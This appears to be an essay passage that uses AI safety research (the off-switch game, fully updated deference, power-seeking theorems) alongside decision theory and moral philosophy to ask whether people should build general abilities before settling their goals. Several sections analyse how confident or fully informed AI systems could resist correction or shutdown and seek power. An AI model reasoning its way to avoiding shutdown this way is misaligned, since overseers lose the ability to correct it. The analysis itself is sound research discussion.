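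*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates the game with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book Alice into an expensive hotel. For all Rob knows, the booking's value to her could be anything from −40 to 60, with every value equally likely. Not booking is worth 0. If Rob books without asking, the average result is 10. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice will say yes, and when she does, the booking is worth 30 on average. Otherwise she gets 0. So asking is worth 0.6 × 30, or 18, on average.

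Asking helps because Alice turns down exactly the bookings that would have been bad for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot like Rob never does worse by asking first, if the human chooses rationally, and does better if it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. So Rob can get better at booking hotels long before it knows what Alice likes, provided it keeps asking her.

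The example also casts doubt on the rule's use of confidence. Suppose the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90, so that Rob is 90% sure Alice would like it. Booking at once is now worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so Rob gains only 0.5 by asking, and it would gain nothing if it were certain. The rule lets an agent become more capable once it is confident, but in this game a confident robot has the least reason to accept correction. This is a problem only if its confidence is unjustified, because the robot has then passed the rule's test and is also hard to stop. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident system will be difficult to correct, though they add that an underconfident one will be ineffective.

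All this depends on the human being a good judge. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool to show the child a big red off switch. Neth supposes that Alice sometimes gives the wrong answer, perhaps because Rob mishears her or because she is fooling herself about what she wants. When Rob is 90% sure she would like the hotel, booking without asking becomes the better choice once she is wrong about 1.2% of the time. By the same arithmetic, the less confident Rob of the first example should ask unless she is wrong more than about 31% of the time. So the more confident a robot is, the more reliable its adviser must be for asking to be worthwhile. According to *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a system with no uncertainty never does best by deferring to a human who makes mistakes.

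Neth points out that Rob can reasonably overrule Alice if it had good grounds for its opinion of the hotel. But if Rob started with strange assumptions, it will overrule her just as readily. This matters much more when the plan is to stop climate change in a way that permanently turns the sky orange. The point of making Rob unsure of Alice's preferences was to avoid having to specify them correctly, but Neth thinks specifying the right starting assumptions about them is presumably just as hard.

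*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models a human and an AI who each have only a partial view of the situation and may know things the other doesn't. It finds that the AI sometimes does better by avoiding shutdown, even when the human chooses perfectly. A doctor who has seen a scan that her patient hasn't might be similarly tempted to go ahead without asking.

### When the machine has learned enough

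Arbital, an online reference work that covers AI safety, raises a deeper objection in *Problem of fully updated deference*. It describes an AI that thinks one of three goals is right but doesn't know which, and believes its programmers do. The AI starts to pursue one goal and sees them reaching for the off switch, so it infers that this goal is wrong. If the other two goals conflict, shutting down and letting the programmers pursue the right one may well be better than a compromise between the two.

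But the AI can instead avoid being shut down, study the programmers until it works out which goal is right, and then pursue that goal itself, perhaps much better than they could. Once it has learned all it can, it has no more reason to defer to them. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist being shut down now.

Arbital accepts that if the AI were certain to end up with the right goal, people could tell it to improve itself as fast as it liked. But the AI's assumptions may lead it to the wrong goal however much evidence it collects. The essay *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour, and isn't quite sure which colour that is. This AI would welcome advice about the colour, but nobody could persuade it to give up making paperclips.

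So the objection seems to show that uncertainty is not enough. A system accepts correction only about what it is unsure of, and it may be sure of the wrong things. This happens to people too. A student who can't decide between surgery and psychiatry may ask everyone she knows which to choose and never hear a reason not to become a doctor.

### How people differ from the machines in the argument

People can't have just any combination of ability and goals, since they have similar bodies and grow up needing one another. But Sima Guang's clever scoundrels show that a person can be very able and have bad aims, which is all the independence the argument needs. The argument fits people less well because their gains in ability are smaller. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues) is about machines that make themselves smarter, notice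 further improvements, and quickly leave human intelligence far behind. A student who takes a chemistry course becomes somewhat better at chemistry. In the table, she might move from 1 to 3, where more ability helps even though her list of goals is incomplete. If she was already at 5, any further increase does harm, but going from 5 to 6 loses only half a point.

Some people do become much more capable all at once, though usually by gaining power over others rather than by learning. A general who seizes a government can do far more than he could the week before, even though his intelligence and opinions haven't changed. The argument about machines applies much better to him than to the student.

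People also want many things at once. The recommender system optimizes only what is on its list, so it keeps going even as the community's well-being falls to zero. But if the student decides that only marks matter, she will still get tired, hungry and lonely, and these feelings will probably lead her back, sooner or later, to some of what she left out, such as sleep, food and friends.

This protects her better than it protects other people. She feels her own exhaustion whether she wants to or not, but she may not notice that her brother is hurt, and she may never learn how one of her shortcuts harmed a patient. Having many desires also doesn't help someone who has let one of them take over, as can happen with gambling or a cause. The comparison with machines is therefore closer than it looks when the harm is to others.

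Correction is also usually easier with people. The student's teachers know more medicine than she does, her friends know her well, and a hospital can dismiss her. She may resist, as Omohundro's robot would, but she can't copy herself or do without everyone's help. But her advisers have interests of their own. Her parents may want a doctor in the family and so tell her that medicine suits her. Rob's case suggests that she should keep listening to imperfect advisers while she is very unsure, and can reasonably rely on them less as she gets better evidence of her own.

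People can be less open to correction than the robot, because being unsure what others want makes a person open to correction only if she cares about giving them what they want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the human in their game to a company and the robot to an employee, but they note that the robot has no inherent conflict with the human. The robot goes wrong only because nobody can specify in advance the right incentives for every situation. An employee also wants things for herself, so she may understand perfectly well what the company wants and still not do it.

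When the goals are her own, the student is in a sense both Rob and Alice. She makes the plans, and she learns from her reactions on the ward whether they suit her. She can't mishear herself as Rob might mishear Alice, but Neth notes that people lie to themselves about what they want. Someone who has told her whole family that she loves medicine may find it hard to notice that she is bored.

Speed matters when people can revise a system's goal at regular intervals, a case Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider. If the system might ruin something off the list for a tiny gain, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. But if it wastes nothing and takes from one feature only to add to another, people can keep gaining by giving it the features that matter most at each revision. For the website, those are revenue and engagement until every score reaches 5, when people should stop. These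 gains are guaranteed only if the system doesn't move too far between revisions. It can move at most its speed multiplied by the time between them, so a system that is twice as fast needs revising twice as often. People must also remain able to revise the goal, which is why Omohundro's prediction about off switches matters.

Most human projects are slow enough to give people many chances to revise their goals. The student needs years to become a doctor, and she can reconsider after any term. Some harmful acts are much quicker, such as ordering an attack or publishing instructions for making a poison, and a person may do them during one afternoon of bad judgment. Slowness helps only if she reconsiders. If she works a hundred times more slowly than a machine but reviews her goals a hundred times less often, she goes just as far in the wrong direction before being corrected.

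## Is ability useful whatever one's goals turn out to be?

The student's savings and clear writing would still be useful if she gave up medicine. Cases like this support the main argument against the rule, which is that people who don't know what they will want can still predict that certain abilities will help them get it, so they have a reason to start developing those abilities now. It is less clear how many abilities are like this, and how much people give up by preparing for goals they can't yet name.

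### Parents and the children they prepare

Kant observed in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that parents have their children learn many things because nobody knows which ends a young child will later have. They can't tell whether the child will ever need a particular skill, only that she might. Kant was discussing what he called imperatives of skill, which are instructions for reaching an end, whether or not the end is good. A doctor's instructions for curing a patient and a poisoner's instructions for killing someone are equally good in this respect, because both achieve their purpose.

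Kant also complains that these parents care so much about skill that they usually neglect to teach their children to judge what is worth wanting. This gives some support to the version of the rule that puts settling goals first, since time spent practicing the piano can't be spent learning to judge goals. But Kant objects to the neglect, not to teaching skills. Children can learn both, sometimes in the same lesson, as when a chemistry teacher talks about what people have used poisons for.

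The student also has less time than the child to reconsider her goal. A child of eight who learns to write well has ten years to find out what to write. The student already has a goal and could act on it next autumn, so she may use what she learns now to pursue it before she has had time to doubt it.

Later in the book, Kant argues that people have a duty to develop their talents. He imagines a man whose talent, with some practice, would make him useful for all sorts of purposes, but who is comfortable and would rather enjoy himself. Kant asks whether the man could want everyone to neglect their talents, as if by a law of nature. Kant thinks humanity could survive with everyone idle, but that the man can't want this. A rational being, he argues, necessarily wants all his faculties developed because they serve him for all kinds of possible aims.

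That seems too strong. Nobody has time to develop all their faculties, and someone who is fairly sure he will only ever want to fish and see his friends doesn't contradict himself by ignoring his gift for algebra. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that someone who expects to have aims, but doesn't yet know which, has some reason to want the means to them. Kant himself classes the duty as a wide one, which people usually take to mean that each person may choose which talents to develop and how far.

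Kant doesn't think that talents are good in themselves. He says that intelligence, courage and persistence can become extremely harmful if the person using them lacks a good will, and that a villain's coolness makes him far more dangerous. Socrates told Cleinias much the same thing, though he required wisdom rather than a good will. A student may have a good will, in the sense that she sincerely tries to do what is right, and still not know whether to become a doctor. So Kant's condition gives her no reason to delay developing her abilities.

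Kant also gives a reason to suspect that people may never have the confidence the rule requires. Everyone wants to be happy, but nobody can say definitely and consistently what would make him so. Wealth may bring him envy and worry, and a long life may turn out to be a long misery. Even health is doubtful, because bodily discomfort has often kept people from excesses that perfect health would have allowed. To be certain, he would have to know everything. This doesn't refute the rule, which requires confidence rather than certainty. But the habits Kant recommends, because they work on average, are ones like watching one's diet, being thrifty and polite, and showing restraint. These help with nearly any goal, and a person could adopt them before deciding what to live for.

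### Primary goods

The philosopher John Rawls used a similar idea in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined people choosing the basic principles of their society without knowing their own talents, their class, or their idea of a good life. Even without knowing their plans, they can ask for primary goods, Rawls's term for things it is rational to want whatever else one wants. The social primary goods include rights, liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. The natural ones include health, intelligence and imagination.

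These people are about as unsure of their goals as anyone could be, yet Rawls thinks they have good reason to want more of these things rather than less. If he is right, some means are worth having even when one doesn't know one's goals.

Rawls's list may be less neutral than it looks. A large income helps someone who wants to travel far more than it helps a hermit. The hermit can give the money away, but a society that values income highly may leave him few quiet places to live. In a later edition, Rawls based the list on what people need as citizens, a narrower claim than that every human being would want these things. The people he imagines are also choosing rules, and they want wealth within a system of laws that limits what anyone may do with it. His argument therefore gives less support to seeking power where no such limits exist.

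### What an extra option is worth

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied someone who chooses a set of options now and will pick one thing from it later. If she knew exactly what she would want, she would care only about the best thing in each set. Kreps was interested in people who never think a set worse than a smaller set contained in it, and who may strictly prefer two sets combined to either one alone. He showed that such people choose as if they were uncertain about their future tastes. In a simple version of the model, the value of a set of options *A* is

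*V*(*A*) = the sum, over every possible taste *s*, of *p*(*s*) × the value of the best option in *A* under *s*,

where *p*(*s*) is the chance that she will have taste *s*.

Suppose, for illustration, that the student is equally likely to end up loving medicine or furniture-making. If she loves medicine, a medical career is worth 10 to her and a workshop is worth 2. If she loves furniture-making, the workshop is worth 8 and the medical career is worth 1. If she is only able to go into medicine, her expected value is half of 10 plus half of 1, or 5.5. If she is only able to open a workshop, it is 5. If she is able to do either, it is half of 10 plus half of 8, or 9. Adding the ability to open a workshop to the ability to go into medicine therefore raises her expected value by 3.5, even though there is an even chance that she will never use it.

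An extra option can't reduce this value, because whatever her taste turns out to be, the best thing in the larger set is at least as good as the best thing in the smaller one. This assumes she later chooses according to the right taste, since someone who chooses badly may do worse with more to choose from. It also assumes that keeping an option open doesn't use up anything she values. If keeping the workshop open takes evenings worth more than 3.5 to her, she should give it up.

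In the model, whatever she later wants counts as the right answer, which fits the view that reasons depend on desires. But if some things are worth doing whether or not anyone wants them, each *s* has to stand for a possible truth about what is worthwhile, and the model has to assume that she knows which one is true by the time she chooses. That is a much stronger assumption than that she will notice whether she likes sawing wood.

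Some people prefer to have fewer options, as someone on a diet might prefer not to have cake in the house. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extended the model to allow for this preference for commitment. Ahn and Sarver looked at both stages together and worked out when the tastes a person prepares for match those she turns out to have, and when she completely overlooks some of her future tastes. If the student has never imagined wanting to make furniture, she will think that medicine alone is worth 10 and that adding the workshop is worth nothing, so she won't pay anything to keep that option.

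General abilities offer some protection against this mistake because they help with goals that nobody thought to list. The student can spend her savings on chisels as easily as on textbooks, even if she didn't foresee wanting chisels when she saved.

### Specific training, general training or waiting

Whether it makes sense to start with general abilities depends on how sure a person is of her goal and how much she loses by waiting. As another example, suppose a specific ability, such as knowledge of drug doses, is worth 10 to the student if medicine is the right goal and 0 if it isn't. A general ability, such as clear writing, is worth 6 either way. She can also wait until she knows which goal is right and then train for it, but starting late loses a fraction *d* of the 10. Let *p* be the chance that medicine is right.

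- Specific training now is worth 10*p*.
- General training now is worth 6.
- Waiting is worth 10(1 − *d*).

So specific training beats general training when *p* is above 0.6, and waiting beats general training when *d* is below 0.4. Specific training beats waiting when *p* is above 1 − *d*.

| Chance that medicine is right | Best choice if waiting loses 10% | Best choice if waiting loses 30% | Best choice if waiting loses 50% |
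|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Wait (9) | Wait (7) | General training (6) |
| 65% | Wait (9) | Wait (7) | Specific training (6.5) |
| 80% | Wait (9) | Specific training (8) | Specific training (8) |
| 95% | Specific training (9.5) | Specific training (9.5) | Specific training (9.5) |

General training does surprisingly badly here. It is the best choice only when the student is very unsure what she wants and would lose a lot by waiting. If she can find out what she wants without losing much, she should do that first and then train for it, which roughly follows the rule. If she is already fairly sure she wants to go into medicine, she should start training for it.

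But the example assumes that waiting tells her which goal is right. If she would still have only a 75% chance of choosing correctly afterwards, waiting is worth 7.5(1 − *d*) and beats general training only if *d* is less than 20%. People who wait without trying to find out what they want may lose time and learn nothing.

The example also makes her choose only one of the three. If she can practise writing while she finds out what to do, and this adds 3 to whatever comes later, then waiting is worth 8 even if it loses half of the 10. Starting on drug doses at once would be better only if she were more than 80% sure of medicine. Practising a general skill while working out what to do is probably the best choice for most people who are unsure, and the modest version of the rule allows it, though the strict version does not.

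All these figures leave out harm, and the general ability is worth 6 only if she ends up with a goal worth pursuing.

### Why most goals favour keeping options open

General abilities can exist only if different goals require some of the same skills or equipment. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) prove that in many simplified worlds, some positions are useful for most goals. These worlds are Markov decision processes, which consist of states and actions, where taking an action in a given state leads to other states with fixed probabilities. A goal is represented by a reward function, which gives every state a number. Turner and colleagues ask what the best possible plan looks like for most reward functions.

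There are infinitely many reward functions, so "most" needs a definition. Any reward function can be shuffled so that the same rewards go to different states. The claim is that, whichever function one starts with, at least as many of its shuffled versions favour keeping options open as favour closing them off.

For example, suppose an agent can either stop permanently now or carry on and later settle in one of two other places. It cares only about its average reward in the long run. The three outcomes have rewards of 3, 2 and 1, in some order. Of the six possible orders, stopping is best in the two where it gets the 3, and carrying on is best in the other four. If there were nine other places to settle and ten different rewards, stopping would be best in only a tenth of the orders. So even without knowing the agent's goal, we can tell that it would probably do better to carry on.

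Turner and colleagues prove two main results of this sort. The first holds however patient the agent is, but it requires the options that follow one action to include a copy of all the options that follow the other, a condition they describe as hard to satisfy. The second holds in many more environments, but only for an agent that maximises its average reward over an endless future. Such an agent tends to head for larger sets of places where it could end up. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favour avoiding the ghosts, because a dead player stays on one final screen for ever. Most of these reward functions have nothing to do with the usual score.

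They also define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. It is roughly how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many reward functions, leaving out any reward for already being in that state. If rewards are random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A state has a power of 2/3 if the agent can either stay there or move to one other state and stay there, because 2/3 is the average of the larger of two such numbers. This is close to Kreps's calculation, with reward functions in place of tastes.

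So the parents' hunch has some support. But the theorems apply to agents that act optimally in a finite world and can see exactly which state they are in, and people don't do either. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to hold more widely but haven't proved it. The assumption of an endless future also matters a lot. An agent that cares only about its average reward over eternity loses nothing by spending ten years getting into a better position, but the student would lose most of her twenties.

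The proofs also count every shuffled version of a reward function equally, though Turner and colleagues note that some may be more likely than others in practice. Human goals are not a random sample. Many people want to live near their families and do a job they already know, and they may gain little from extra options. The paper also includes an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions.

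A position that helps with most goals also helps with most bad ones. Turner and colleagues suggest that agents maximising average reward would generally stop people from switching them off if they could. This fits Omohundro's prediction about the chess-playing robot.

### The price of being ready for anything

Preparing for every goal takes more work than preparing for one. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) works out how much more for an agent learning an unfamiliar environment. The agent makes many attempts, each lasting a fixed number of steps, and records where its actions lead, but receives no reward. It then receives a reward function and must use its records to find a nearly optimal plan without exploring further.

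Let *S* be the number of states, *A* the number of actions, *H* the number of steps in an attempt, and *ε* how far short of the best plan the agent may fall. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an agent that knows its reward function from the start needs roughly *SAH*²/*ε*² attempts. An agent that must be ready for any reward function needs at least about *S*²*AH*²/*ε*², or *S* times as many. With a thousand states, it must therefore explore about a thousand times as much.

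The reason is roughly that an agent with a known goal only has to learn how good each action is for that goal. An agent that may receive any goal has to learn how likely each action is to lead to each of the *S* states, because any of them could matter.

Jin and colleagues also give a method that nearly reaches this minimum. The agent treats reaching each state in turn as the goal, until it has learned some good ways of getting there. It then picks among all these routes at random and records what happens. It can ignore states that are very hard to reach, such as one that even the best plan would reach once in a million attempts, because they make almost no difference to any plan.

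Children do something similar when they spend a term on the violin and then a term on football, without meaning to become violinists or footballers. The agent also learns in the opposite order to the one the rule recommends, because it learns how to get around before it finds out its goal. This does no harm, because the agent can start again as often as necessary and hurts nobody while it explores, whereas a student who explored surgery by attempting it would endanger patients. The agent is also given its goal, so it never has to work out what the goal should be.

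Preparing for a list of goals takes much less exploration than preparing for every possible goal. Zhang, Ma and Singla (2020), in *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that must do well at *N* tasks after exploring without a reward. The exploration it needs grows with the logarithm of *N*, so a thousand tasks take only about three times as much as ten. They also prove that some such growth is unavoidable. The added difficulty of not knowing the reward depends on the environment too. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) concludes that there is none in linear Markov decision processes, where known features account for what each action does and the reward it brings.

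These results are about machines in simple environments, so they can only suggest what might be true of people. They suggest that parents can prepare a child for a dozen likely careers with modest extra effort. Preparing her for every possible career would take far more effort, unless most careers require the same few skills. To some extent they do, because nearly every job involves reading, counting and getting on with others, and schools sensibly begin with these. After that, general preparation is likely to help less. By seventeen she has most of these skills, so another year of preparing for everything may help her less than a year of finding out what she wants.

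### When nobody can see the long run

So far, "useful" has meant helping a person achieve whatever she ends up wanting. But some people already want to do as much good as possible for everyone, however far away in space or time. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Resource guide*, argues that once these people properly account for how little they know, they can't tell whether an action's total effects will be better or worse than those of the alternative. If he is right, they also can't tell whether it is good to become more able.

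His argument starts from the fact that an action may affect the very distant future in ways nobody has thought of. People also have only a rough picture of the possibilities they do know about. So they can't justify a single figure for an action's expected value, only a wide range. *Cluelessness*, a summary of the argument, concludes that these values are too imprecise to compare. If so, nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other because of its total consequences.

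Participants in *Cluelessness Critiques Week*, an online discussion of the argument, debated a standard of comparison called maximality. On this standard, one action rules out another only if it has a higher expected value under every set of probabilities that a person considers reasonable. Suppose a person considers two sets reasonable. Studying is worth −4 under one and 6 under the other, while resting is worth 0 under both, so neither action rules out the other. If studying also brings a certain benefit worth 1, its values become −3 and 7, and still neither action rules out the other. So a weak reason to think that learning usually turns out well isn't enough to rule out resting.

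One natural response is what people in this debate call low-footprint capacity-building, which means saving money, doing research, and leaving the difficult decisions to a later self who knows more. This is close to acquiring general ability, and DiGiovanni thinks that it fails too. Suppose someone spends her free time studying whether some project would do good instead of reading about virtue ethics. Her studies may bring different plans to mind, and she may end up attempting something worse. He admits that this can sound like nitpicking, but he thinks it sounds that way because people give too much weight to the consequences they intend and imagine that their later selves will carry on perfectly from where they left off.

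*Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me*, a comment in the discussion, defends learning. It seems absurd to its author that even trying to become less clueless should be no better justified than acting at random. Our later selves differ from our present ones, but perhaps not by enough to make the decision impossible. Learning can go wrong in any field, but people don't usually conclude that they should give it up, so the author asks why doing good for everyone should be the exception.

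According to the same comment, though, learning can make a person less sure, as in an effect called dilation. Suppose you know that a coin is fair, so the chance of heads is exactly 50%. You have very little idea whether it is raining in a distant town, so the chance of rain could be anything from 10% to 90%. A friend who knows how the coin landed and whether it is raining then tells you that either the coin landed heads and it is raining, or it landed tails and it isn't. Now the chance of heads is the same as the chance of rain, which could be anything from 10% to 90%, so you know less than before about whether to bet on heads, even though what you learned is true. Some people who reason with ranges of probabilities would even pay not to hear such things.

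Dilation shows that "more knowledge can't hurt" is false as a general principle for people who reason in this way, but not that learning is usually a bad idea. The friend's remark, for example, would be very useful to someone who could then telephone the town.

Impartial altruism may be special because people can't see many of its results. The student gets her marks each term and finds out within a few years whether patients like her, so she has a good chance of noticing if her way of learning is a bad one. But she will never find out how her choices affected people a thousand years from now. People have good evidence that learning helps when they can see the results, but much weaker evidence otherwise.

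In *Cluelessness Critiques Week*, some participants looked for actions that are clearly better than others. One compared giving a tenth of one's income to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to people in extreme poverty, with taking a nice holiday. Money does more for the poor than for the rich, and the participant could think of no plausible probabilities that would make the holiday better. Another replied that the gift might lead to more animal farming, or slightly increase the population and so speed up dangerous technology. Someone else asked DiGiovanni whether he had ever taken an action, even breathing, that he should have preferred in advance for its total consequences. He thought not, and said he would make an exception for someone trapped in a box, but he couldn't think of a real case like it.

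According to *Cluelessness*, the argument doesn't imply that nothing anyone does matters, all things considered, because people can still have other reasons for what they do, such as honesty or love for their families. *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare* agrees that cluelessness is a serious problem but recommends starting with the reasons for and against a particular action, rather than with the welfare of the whole world. On this approach, the student has a reason to learn first aid because someone may collapse in front of her, even if she can't predict the long-term effects of learning it.

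At least one essay written for the accompanying competition argues that low-footprint capacity-building is better than doing nothing, but DiGiovanni replied in the thread that he wasn't yet convinced. If his doubts are justified, someone who cares only about the good of everyone can't assume that general abilities will help. But the rule does no better by that standard, because putting off learning also has unknown effects on the distant future. A person can also hardly become confident in her goals without learning anything.

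## Can an ability be held without being used on the wrong goal?

The case for general abilities assumes that the student can leave an ability unused until she knows what to use it for. The rule's proposer objected only to achieving wrong goals, so the two sides disagree substantially only if having an ability changes what a person does or wants.

### The student on Monday and on Friday

One commenter in the 2016 discussion brought up hyperbolic discounting, in which people overweight the near future. In the usual formula, something that will be worth *A* in *D* days is worth

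*A*/(1 + *kD*)

to a person now, where *k* measures how impatient she is.

Suppose that *k* is 1 for the student, and that her friends are going out on Friday. The night out will be worth 10 to her when it comes. If she stays in and studies, she will get a good mark the following Monday, and the mark will be worth 25 to her then.

| Day on which she compares them | Night out | Good mark | What she prefers |
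|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2.0 | 3.1 | Studying |
| Wednesday | 3.3 | 4.2 | Studying |
| Thursday | 5.0 | 5.0 | Neither |
| Friday | 10.0 | 6.3 | Going out |

She learns nothing new during the week. On Monday, the mark is seven days away and the night out is four days away, so both seem distant and she prefers the bigger reward. On Friday, the night out has arrived, but the mark is still three days away.

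Impatience alone doesn't cause this reversal. If everything lost 20% of its value for each day of delay, the mark would be worth 1.28 times as much as the night out whenever she compared them, so she would always prefer to study. If everything lost 30% a day, she would always prefer to go out.

So the student may spend her money and her free evening on something she rejected four days earlier. The commenter asked whether someone prone to this should precommit, which means taking power from their future self so that it acts on their present wishes instead of its own. On Monday, for example, the student could promise to look after her cousin on Friday night.

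The rule's proposer replied that you can't know whether your present or future self is correct without a model of your goals, but added that most people side with the patient self because hyperbolic discounting leads to regret. If, as the commenter claims, a person's present goal is always the correct one, then the student is right both to make the promise on Monday and to resent it on Friday.

Regret doesn't settle the matter either. When the marks come out, the student may wish she had studied, but she may be overweighting the mark because it is near, just as she overweighted the night out on Friday. It would be more informative to ask her on Friday what she would choose if both the night out and the mark were a week later. If she would rather study, only nearness has changed her mind. If she would still rather go out, perhaps because a friend is moving abroad, she has a reason that she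 didn't have on Monday, and the promise to her cousin stops her acting on it.

Precommitment is also an ability, and it serves whatever goal a person has when she uses it. A student who is excited about medicine in September might promise her family that she will finish the degree. The promise makes it harder for her to quit out of laziness, but it also makes it harder to quit because of something she learns in October.

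### An option that does harm without being chosen

In Kreps's model, an extra option never makes a person worse off. *Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) models people for whom it can. In its example, a woman deciding on lunch prefers a vegetarian dish to a hamburger in the morning, but will crave the hamburger at lunchtime. She can go to a vegetarian restaurant, or go somewhere that serves both and resist the hamburger.

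Each dish has two scores. The first, *u*, is how good she thinks it is when nothing is tempting her. The other, *v*, is how strongly it tempts her at lunchtime. The value of a menu *A* is then

*U*(*A*) = the highest *u* + *v* of any dish in *A* − the highest *v* of any dish in *A*.

At lunchtime she picks the dish with the highest *u* + *v*, a compromise between her judgment and her craving. If this isn't the most tempting dish, she has to make an effort to resist the one that is, and the effort makes her worse off by the difference between the two dishes' *v* scores.

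Suppose the vegetarian dish has a *u* of 10 and a *v* of 1, and the hamburger has 4 for each. A restaurant that serves only the vegetarian dish is worth 11 − 1, or 10. One that serves only hamburgers is worth 8 − 4, or 4. If a restaurant serves both, she chooses the vegetarian dish, because 11 is more than 8, but lunch there is worth only 11 − 4, or 7. Having the hamburger on the menu lowers the value of her lunch by 3, even though she doesn't eat it.

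If her craving is stronger and the hamburger's *v* is 9, its total is 13 and she gives in. The restaurant that serves both is then worth 13 − 9, or 4, the same as one that serves only hamburgers. In general, adding a tempting option to a better one lowers the menu's value to her by the effort of resisting or the loss from giving in, whichever is smaller.

An ability may be a burden even to someone who never misuses it. A reformed gambler who is very good at poker might never play again, but he may have to make an effort every Friday to stay away. Someone who never learned to play well probably finds that easier.

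Gul and Pesendorfer contrast their model with an older approach that goes back to Strotz in 1955. In that approach, a person's preferences change over time, and her earlier self tries to outwit her later one. Removing an option is then clearly an improvement only if it makes all her selves better off. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, her preferences don't change, so she is simply better off without the hamburger. *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2002) also uses their approach to explain reversals like the student's.

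The model assumes an answer to the question of which self is correct. It takes the woman's morning ranking as the standard and treats whatever pulls against it as temptation. That seems fair if she gave up meat for her health. But if she did it to please friends she no longer likes, her craving may be a reason to reconsider.

The model also assumes that only the most tempting option matters. Gul and Pesendorfer accept that temptations might add up, so that two menus together are worse than either alone, but they leave such cases out to keep the model simple. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini later argued that this excludes plausible forms of temptation, some of which may matter in practice. The omission could matter for abilities, because people often gain several at once. A student who could cope with either money or free evenings may struggle with both.

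### Owen and his video games

Sometimes a person can't tell a temptation from a goal. A writer who taught techniques for planning and forming habits gave the example of Owen, who wants to get work done but often plays video games instead. He feels guilty because this doesn't fit how he sees himself. Then he learns the techniques and tries to break the habit.

The writer worries that Owen will fight his desire to play games without first finding out why he plays. Perhaps games are his only rest, or the only time he talks to his brother. His techniques work for goals he can state, and he would name work rather than games. As he gets better at the techniques, he will more often put his stated goals ahead of his other desires, whether or not those goals matter more.

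Owen is an invented example, so he doesn't show that this happens often. Many people who play too many games would be glad to stop. But the example suggests that an ability can favour some goals over others. It is easier to plan for writing a thousand words a day than for being good company, so someone who gets better at planning may drift towards goals that are easy to plan for. In that case, planning isn't quite as general as it seems.

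Owen could give up games for a month and then ask himself whether he misses them, and what else he misses. That would be better than deleting his account and throwing away the console, because he could still start playing again.

### How practice makes a goal harder to leave

Even an ability that doesn't tempt anyone can cause entrenchment. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, describe how organisations choose between methods while getting better at the ones they use, so a method's results depend on both its potential and how much the organisation has practised it. In what they call a competency trap, an organisation does well enough with an inferior method to keep using it, and so never gets enough practice with a better one for it to be worth using. One of their examples is the standard typewriter keyboard.

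Their review also gives a formula that we can use to see how this works. Research on aircraft production found that the labour needed for each airframe fell as a factory built more of them, roughly according to

*C*ₙ = *C*₁*n*⁻ᵃ,

where *C*₁ is the cost of the first airframe, *C*ₙ is the cost of the *n*th, and *a* measures how fast the factory learns.

Suppose the student takes up furniture-making and can make chairs by either of two methods. With the old method, her first chair takes 10 hours and *a* is 0.1, so each doubling of her experience cuts the time per chair by about 7%. With the new method, her first chair takes 12 hours but *a* is 0.3, so each doubling cuts the time per chair by about 19%. We can compare switching at the start with switching after a hundred chairs, assuming that practice with one method doesn't help with the other.

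| | Beginner | After 100 chairs by the old method |
|---|---|---|
| Hours for the next chair by the old method | 10 | 6.3 |
| Hours for the first chair by the new method | 12 | 12 |
| First new-method chair that is quicker | Third | Ninth |
| Hours lost before then | 2.4 | 15.6 |
| New-method chair by which switching has saved time overall | Sixth | Twenty-fifth |

A beginner who tries both methods will probably learn within a few days that the new one is better. A student who has already made a hundred chairs by the old method may try the new one four or five times, find it slower every time, and reasonably conclude that it is worse. But her hundredth chair by the new method would take 3 hours, while her two-hundredth by the old one would take 5.9.

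Levitt and March say that people are less likely to stay in such a trap if the new method is much better, or if they learn it quickly. If *a* were 0.5 for the new method, it would be quicker from the fourth chair. But learning quickly which method to prefer makes the trap more likely, because someone who chooses the old method after two chairs never makes a ninth with the new one. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* similarly says that getting better at existing procedures makes experimenting with others less attractive.

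These traps concern methods, but something similar can happen with goals. After a year of practice papers, the student does well at chemistry, enjoys doing well, and gets praise from her teachers. The first table she makes, by contrast, wobbles. If she compares how chemistry and making tables feel, she will prefer chemistry, partly because she has practised it more.

She may still be right to keep using the old method. If she wanted to make only ten more chairs, it would be quicker overall, even though she should never have started with it. Similarly, a doctor of sixty who realises she should have been a furniture-maker may do best to remain a doctor. Entrenchment does the most harm when a person has many years left and mistakes her lack of practice at something for a lack of interest in it.

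People can also get better at defending their goals. According to Levitt and March, decision-makers often seem able to reinterpret their aims or results as a success, even when they have fallen well short. People who favour a policy also tend to take its failure as a sign that people didn't pursue it hard enough.

Skill in reasoning could make someone more or less likely to catch a mistaken goal. A student who is good at finding flaws in arguments may find the flaw in her own case for medicine, or she may use the skill only on people who tell her to give it up, which makes her less likely to catch a mistake. In the earlier table where a wrong goal does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, lowering the chance of catching a mistake from 90% to 50% raises the confidence she needs in her goal from 47% to 82%. Whether it is safe for her to get better at arguing therefore depends a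 lot on whether she tests her own arguments as well as other people's.

### What people do with power

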